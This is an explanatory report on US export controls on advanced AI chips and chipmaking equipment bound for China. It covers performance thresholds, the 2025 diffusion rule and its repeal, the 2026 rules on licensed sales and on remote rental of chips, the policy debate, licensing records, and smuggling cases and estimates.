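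Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. Because Nvidia kept the large H100-sized chip, its performance density is only 2.9, also just below the limit of 3.2.

Neither measure captured memory speed. The H20's memory can deliver 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's 3,350. When a model answers a question, the chip has to read the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processing power. The H20 was therefore good at running models, though poor for training. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the H20 to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, on a named company and for specified items, without changing the published thresholds.

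The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to make it harder to route chips through a third country. BIS would normally approve exports to most of the added countries and refuse those to China and other places under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The rule also introduced the licence requirement for companies based in China or another D:5 country, wherever they operate. BIS was still explaining that requirement in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

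### Memory and chipmaking equipment

China could avoid these thresholds by making its own chips, so the United States also restricts the machines and components it would need to do so. The October 2022 rule required licences for some advanced chipmaking equipment, and for many other items if the exporter knew they were going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. It also barred American citizens and residents from supporting production at those factories without a licence, which affected engineers who installed and repaired the machines.

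Much of this depends on what counts as an advanced chip. The definition, as Holland & Knight (2024) set it out after an update that December, covers:

- Logic chips, which do the processing, if they have a technology node of 16/14 nanometres or less or use the three-dimensional transistors common at that level. The node is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology.
- Flash memory chips with 128 or more layers.
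- DRAM, the fast working memory in computers, if its cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it packs data above a set density.

A Chinese factory that makes older chips for cars or appliances can still buy a lot of equipment. But the same machines may also be able to make advanced chips, and once they are delivered, a foreign supplier has trouble checking which kind the factory is making.

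American controls alone would have left large gaps, because ASML is Dutch and several other leading equipment makers are Japanese. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands added ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which are older technology but can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory prints each layer several times. Mondaq describes the American equipment rule of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The American rule also covered some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began licensing those machines itself.

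In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory. It created eight new entries on the control list and revised eight others, for memory, equipment and related software, and extended its authority over more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The memory control applies above a bandwidth density of 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded. SK Hynix and Samsung must also comply, because they use American technology. The control stopped Huawei from buying memory stacks to put beside its own chips. Nvidia could still sell the same kind of memory inside an H20, because memory already packaged with a processor is judged as part of the processor.

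The American equipment rules of December 2024 exempted exports from countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. That gave both governments a reason to keep their own rules close to the American ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published its last major rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before leaving office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement depending on the destination, which in effect sorted countries into three tiers.

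The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, formed the top tier. Companies based there could receive chips without applying for a licence. China and the other arms-embargoed countries formed the bottom tier, and BIS would refuse nearly all exports to them. Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier. BIS would normally approve exports to them up to a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

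Two exceptions eased the limit for countries in the middle. A single buyer could receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, each year without a licence. Large cloud companies could also apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in many countries. The authorisation required them to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

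The rule also created the first American control specifically for model weights, classified as 4E091. It covered closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in allied countries. Developers could still let foreign customers use a model over the internet, because the weights stayed on the developers' own servers.

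BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, just before most of the obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and publish a replacement. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that it therefore could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. Exporters had to choose between following a regulation that was still on the books and following the administration's instruction, in a press release, to ignore it. BIS formally removed the regulation on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

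### Does any control on model weights remain?

The US no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights. According to National Law Review, the November rule deleted that control, 4E091, along with the related foreign direct product rule, which would have covered some weights trained abroad on American chips. Neither covered open weights, and US export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can download.

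The US government still has more general powers to control AI models. BIS has warned that Americans may need a licence to knowingly help train AI models for parties based in China or another D:5 country if the models could be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Commerce can also impose restrictions by sending a company a letter, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. So a developer that wants to send closed weights abroad no longer has a threshold to check, but it can't be certain that the government will allow it.

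China may soon have a more explicit rule than the United States. Its October 2026 draft would require a licence to export model weights trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS abolished the same threshold a month later.

### January 2026: a conditional route to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out which chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. These are the figures for some leading chips:

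| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP. The B200 far exceeds both limits. BIS named the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X is less than 1% below the processing limit, so BIS probably chose the limit with that chip in mind.

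A chip under both limits also has to be on sale in the United States already, and the exporter has to certify that:

- American buyers will not face delays because of the sale, and the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
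- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test a sample from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips match the application.
- The Chinese recipient will check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network.

The exporter must also name any remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other countries or territories.

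If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the 50% limit would allow it to ship up to 500,000 to China. The same limit would be a serious obstacle for the H20, despite that chip's low performance, because Nvidia made it for the Chinese market and half of its American sales would be close to zero.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States for testing before going to China. If Alibaba wanted H200s for a data centre it owned in Malaysia, BIS would still refuse by default.

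BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year, but one application can cover a very large number of chips. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If most were H200s, delivering them would have nearly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which was roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. None had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

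### November 2026: controlling who rents the chips

Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently still rent one in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals through a new section 744.24 of the export regulations.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. This total covers all the chips those companies can use, whether at one data centre or across several "linked" ones that share work, even if only a network connects them.

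"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it didn't know, a chip seller must get the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a covered country indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as requiring sellers to know their customers' customers.

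The obligation continues after delivery. When a supplier ships chips without a licence, it must warn the recipient that renting them to covered companies above the limit will require a licence. The data centre's operator is then responsible, even if somebody else imported the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the requirement also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. Without this rule, a Chinese developer could avoid the requirement by hiring a Singaporean firm to do the training.

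Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

BIS excluded computing power used only to rank or recommend products and content. ByteDance could therefore rent chips abroad to choose which videos to show its users, provided the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion would not cover a system that generates videos. National Law Review points out that the rule also doesn't cover chips rented in an American data centre, even by a Chinese customer, because those chips have not been exported.

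BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. On its reading, the October 2023 rule required a licence for a Chinese company to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and BIS has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. The rented chips total less than 12 million TPP, but the older rule applies because they make up more than half of the centre's computing power. If a centre with 100,000 H100s rents 5,000 to a Chinese company, that share is only 5%, so the older rule doesn't apply. But the rented chips total 79 million TPP, well above the 12 million threshold.

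The rule's separate licence requirement covers Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. To use the exemption for American-headquartered recipients, suppliers must report each shipment's product, quantity, TPP and final destination to BIS every month. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes clear that this exemption does not apply to section 744.24. Microsoft therefore still needs a licence if it knows it will rent more than 12 million TPP of its chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies.

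BIS also tightened its rules for chip factories, which often can't tell what a customer's design is for. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way is for the designer to be one that BIS has approved or authorised, and another is to certify certain facts about the finished chip. The November rule removed two of the alternatives for designers from China, the other countries that already faced licence requirements, and the five new ones. Chinese designers now have fewer ways to get an advanced chip made in Taiwan by presenting it as something else.

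### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The limit of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s or H200s, which count for 15,832 each. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks, would exceed it. Each H100-equivalent in the machines OpenAI rents needs about 1.1 kilowatts, and at that rate 758 chips would draw less than 1 megawatt. BIS's guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

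A rough estimate of what these chips could train starts with 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second. Real training runs reach only part of this because chips wait for data and for one another, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer using 758 H100s would complete about a ninth of that in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could be up to twice as fast, but that would still be too slow to train a 2026 frontier model.

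Useful work can take less computing than a frontier-scale run, though. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which process data as fast as H100s. On 758 such chips, that would take about five months. A Chinese developer could also use rented chips below the limit for experiments or to run finished models, and its supplier would not need a licence under section 744.24. It might rent from several data centres too, provided they didn't share its work closely enough to count as linked.

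The Biden-era rule would have let a single buyer in most countries import more than twice this amount each year without a licence. But that rule counted what a buyer received, while the new limit counts what companies from China and other D:5 countries can use.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

The law behind these rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets BIS regulate the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. A chip is clearly an item, but it's less clear that BIS can regulate computing time on a chip that stays where it is.

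BIS's earlier guidance held that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress would have to give it the power to regulate remote access. The bill would do so and let BIS issue licences and penalties. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule.

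BIS answers that it is still regulating the chip. Export rules have long restricted items according to their use, so a seller may need a licence for an ordinary machine tool if it knows the buyer will make missiles with it. The rules also treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. On BIS's view, a data centre that starts renting its chips to a Chinese developer changes their use, which is a transfer for which BIS can require a licence.

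This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, where a seller sends a chip abroad knowing how the buyer will use it. It is weaker for a data centre that already owns its chips and was renting them to Chinese customers before the rule existed. The chips haven't moved, and neither their user nor their use has changed. WilmerHale found that the rule does not specifically identify which prohibition the licences for these data centres would lift.

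The bill's history counts against BIS, but not decisively. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they already have, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 does not determine what a 2018 law means. The old guidance probably hurts BIS's case more, because companies relied on it when they signed contracts and built data centres.

A court might not answer the question soon. The 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal regulation. A company would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its authority, or break the rule and argue the point in its defence. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so few companies will want to break the rule to test it.

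Congress could settle the matter first. As of 1 December 2026, lawmakers were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about six weeks before existing data centres need their licences.

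## Why has US policy on chip sales to China kept changing?

Congress has mostly left chip sales to the president, so the policy can change whenever he changes his mind. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. It allowed them again that summer, approved sales of the much faster H200 in December, and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad in November 2026. American officials disagree about whether selling chips to China weakens the US lead in AI or protects it. Trump has also had to weigh each new limit against the risk that China will withhold minerals that American industry needs.

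### The case for denial

Supporters of denial want China to get as few advanced chips as possible, because they expect a shortage to weaken its AI and its military. They include the Republicans John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, and Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as well as senior Democrats such as Gregory Meeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes the sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

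Their best argument is that large imports would increase China's computing power much faster than its own factories could. In July 2025 Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Department that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, would probably make only 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The Huawei figure assumes that output did not grow from the year before, but the argument holds even if the figure is several times too low.

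The main objection to a ban is that it frees Huawei from its strongest competitor, Nvidia. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's and adapt their software to them, which helps Huawei improve. Moolenaar countered in a December 2025 letter, described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, that Huawei can't yet make good enough chips in China. He wrote that its recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next product, made only in Chinese factories, to be worse.

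If he is right, denying China chips can work as long as it lacks the machines to make better chips of its own. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that export controls on those machines were crucial to keeping the American lead.

### The case for managed dependence

Supporters of managed dependence want to sell China older chips, so that Chinese companies keep using American technology and their money helps pay for American research. The best-known supporter is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which stands to profit from the sales. He has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when Trump approved sales of the H200, have also defended selling chips to China.

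The argument for allowing sales relies on how hard it is to switch suppliers. Chinese developers prefer CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite and retest software built on it before moving to Huawei. If they can buy an American chip that is good enough, many may not switch, and Huawei would lose revenue and customers who would have found faults in its products. Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry. He also accepted that there must be "boundaries", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel He Did Not Believe Woman With* (2026).

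Critics doubt that the dependence would last. A company can train models on Nvidia chips while helping Huawei develop a replacement, and DeepSeek has done both. The United States could use the dependence only by threatening to stop sales, and every such threat gives Chinese buyers another reason to look for other suppliers. The research argument looks weak so far. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that licensed H200 sales to China brought in about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from August to October 2026.

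The two positions overlap more than they appear to in public debate. Managed dependence also requires export limits on chipmaking machines, because Chinese companies with good domestic chips would not need American ones. And in July 2025 Moolenaar proposed a moving limit that would keep permitted American chips only slightly ahead of the best that China could mass-produce. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good China's own chips are, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

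### From the H20 to the H200

Lutnick and other officials said Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Lutnick used this claim to justify resuming H20 sales in July 2025. But Moolenaar said the H20 was far better than anything Huawei could then produce, especially in memory.

The H20's return achieved little for either side. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it in late August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*.

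Trump then considered letting Nvidia sell China a weakened version of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, but several cabinet members opposed the idea. On 8 December 2025 he announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power by the US measure. In return, the government would get 25% of the money from those sales.

The government could collect its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why officials chose to tax the chips as imports. A full 25% of the $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia booked from August to October 2026 would be $600 million.

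The charge also made the decision easier to attack. Meeks said it showed that national security was "for sale", according to Lokmat Times' *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025). A payment doesn't make the H200 any safer to sell, and the security rules give no reason to charge for a chip that is already safe. Trump's defenders could reply that a tariff leaves Huawei some room to compete by raising the price for Chinese buyers, but this would undermine the aim of keeping those buyers on Nvidia.

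### Who got the licences

On 19 November 2026 Mast used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. They show that chip companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%.

Figures for several of the buyers come from Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) and from Eastland and Ford. The totals below combine Nvidia and AMD chips and include purchases through subsidiaries.

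| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not named by the committee |
| DiDi | About 100,000 | Not named by the committee |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |

BIS approved only 8% of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba requested. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. Nvidia said the approvals took more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

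The Pentagon lists companies that it believes are helping China's military. Being listed doesn't by itself prevent a company from buying American chips. The four listed companies in the table received 31% of the approved chips, but only Tencent was on the list throughout. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June, after BIS had approved their licences.

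Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, doubted that Commerce had conducted a serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Commerce said its January 2026 rule had added significant security requirements. One requires buyers to screen their own customers, which is weak protection if China's army uses a contractor to hide its involvement. But the records don't show that any buyer planned to give the army access.

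In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee also accused Nvidia of asking to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales to Chinese companies. Huang told lawmakers in December that Nvidia had complied with all US export control laws.

### Why most of the chips did not arrive

An American licence lets a company ship a chip to China, but China can still block its import. By May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

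Slow American reviews caused part of the delay, and Nvidia paused production while it waited. But Beijing was also holding back imports. Sacks had already said in January that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*), and Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had restricted some sales.

Some chips did reach China. Nvidia's sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, then rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May.

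The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) repeats an early November Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others. At the same assumed price, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia booked in its best quarter. They would also be nearly all the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, since about 225,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. BIS may have approved many more later, and Nvidia may not have counted all the waiting chips as sales. The real number could also be much smaller.

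On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped all H200 shipments to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had resigned the week before, after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over alleged chip diversion. The board was also setting up a committee on national security and export controls. Demand elsewhere probably made the decision easier, since Kress said Nvidia had a backlog of orders for its newest chips.

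Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened. Huang has since defended sales to China in Congress, but by 3 December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed.

This episode is evidence against managed dependence, at least in its simple form. Chinese companies wanted hundreds of thousands of American chips, as the theory predicts, but their government was willing to make them wait. Beijing can admit enough H200s to fill urgent gaps and still reserve most of the market for Huawei. Huang may be right to warn about a protected market for Huawei, but American permission to sell did not remove that protection.

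### Chips, minerals and the trade truce

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for motors, electronics and weapons. China also supplies much of the world's gallium, which some chips require. When Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, he hoped for easier exports of rare-earth magnets and gallium, as well as permission to deliver H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. China was expected to ask for looser limits on chipmaking machines.

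The clearest trade so far involves the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025. Under the older rules, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could keep buying if it was not listed itself. The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies, directly or through other firms. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together reach the threshold.

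In November 2025 the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended its export limits on rare earths, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. When the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce ends. China matched this by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

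Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US announced its rule on renting chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Both leaders promised an action plan for stable relations. That week, Trump told Fox News the US might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*.

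Beijing still had other minerals to bargain with. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported in the week of the summit that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later that month. Reimposing the rare-earth limits would have been a much bigger step, because it would probably have ended the truce.

### Commerce, Treasury and Congress

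The administration has never united behind either theory. Some officials privately opposed letting H20 sales resume in 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated that Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Treasury and the State Department then helped draft the November rule, although Commerce issued it. Asked about the split shortly before he left for Shenzhen, Trump said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

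Many members of Congress want to make the limits harder to reverse, and they have introduced several bills:

- The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Microsoft and Amazon supported it, while Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Lawmakers left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip licences, much as it can block foreign arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, with a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).
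- The Chip Security Act, which the same committee approved in March 2026, aims to stop smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking machines and parts. The committee approved it in April 2026.

Sacks opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act because it would limit the president's freedom to bargain with China. Mast replied that Congress should oversee AI chips as it does military equipment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A fixed ban would make policy more predictable for companies and allies, but it would leave the president with less to offer China when the truce comes up for renewal.

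As of 1 December 2026, the permanent version of the AI OVERWATCH ban was still a proposal for the next defence bill. Like the Remote Access Security Act, each of these bills will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, a week before the truce expires.

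## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese companies have obtained or used restricted American chips in four ways that avoid the US licensing system. Smugglers bring chips into China through third countries, which breaks US law. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Some buy chips through subsidiaries or newly founded companies, which may be legal, depending on the product, the date and whether the buyer hides who it works for. Huawei also obtained processors that TSMC had made for a different customer, which US rules prohibited.

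### Smuggling through third countries

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two main smuggling methods in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In the first, shell companies in third countries buy small batches of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy thousands of chips directly from server makers, and re-export some of them. Some sellers told reporters they labelled their shipments as tea or toys. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces.

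On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department unsealed a case about a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, the buyers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner had already pleaded guilty, but their pleas don't establish the guilt of two other men charged in the case.

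The $160 million includes chips that never reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips from the Hao Global plea deal as having arrived, which would be worth about $53 million at $30,000 each.

In March 2026, the Justice Department brought charges involving far more money against people linked to the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having arrived, in April and May 2025, but prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went to China through brokers, because the company had nowhere to store or use so many. An indictment is only an accusation, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

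Other governments have made arrests. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over server sales worth $390 million. *Where Are They Now* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors searched 12 locations in May 2026 and detained three people for allegedly using forged documents to smuggle Super Micro servers to China.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI compares its own estimates with that one and with a later estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk:

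| Estimate | Year covered | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

All three used Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, researchers choose a plausible range for each unknown quantity, have a computer draw thousands of random combinations from those ranges, and report the spread of the resulting totals.

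Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 combines two such calculations. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. Assuming all the allegations are true, the real total would be about 350,000 if outsiders detected 80% of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they detected only 10%. Epoch considers both rates possible and uses 25% as its middle value, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After all adjustments, this method gives a median of 530,000.

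The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Some sold dozens of chips a month and others took orders for thousands, so Epoch assumes that a dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The similar results are weaker evidence than fully independent estimates would be. Both calculations rely on investigative reporting, sometimes about the same chips. ChinaTalk's estimate also builds on the CNAS figure, and Epoch based its dealer calculation on the CNAS model. Nearly 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch's database comes from two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but that confidence depends heavily on the allegations in those two cases.

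Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain this, since a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but can declare the goods truthfully in China. Part of the gap may come from legal trade, however, because Malaysia and China can record the same shipment differently if a Malaysian factory sends servers to China through Singapore.

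### Renting chips abroad

None of the smuggling estimates include the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh gives no method or margin of error for these figures, and the 2027 figure may be too high now that BIS has restricted such rentals.

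Individual contracts can be very large. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report on 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. If these are B200s, their total processing performance is about 1.3 billion, more than 100 times the limit in the November 2026 rule.

Before that rule, renting was generally legal unless the provider supplied a sanctioned customer or a prohibited use such as weapons development. BIS disputes this for Chinese companies that took more than half of a data centre's computing power. Buying the chips already required a licence, even for a Chinese company's data centre abroad.

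In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also rented access to GB300s in Thailand. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken export rules, but renting access in Thailand may have been legal.

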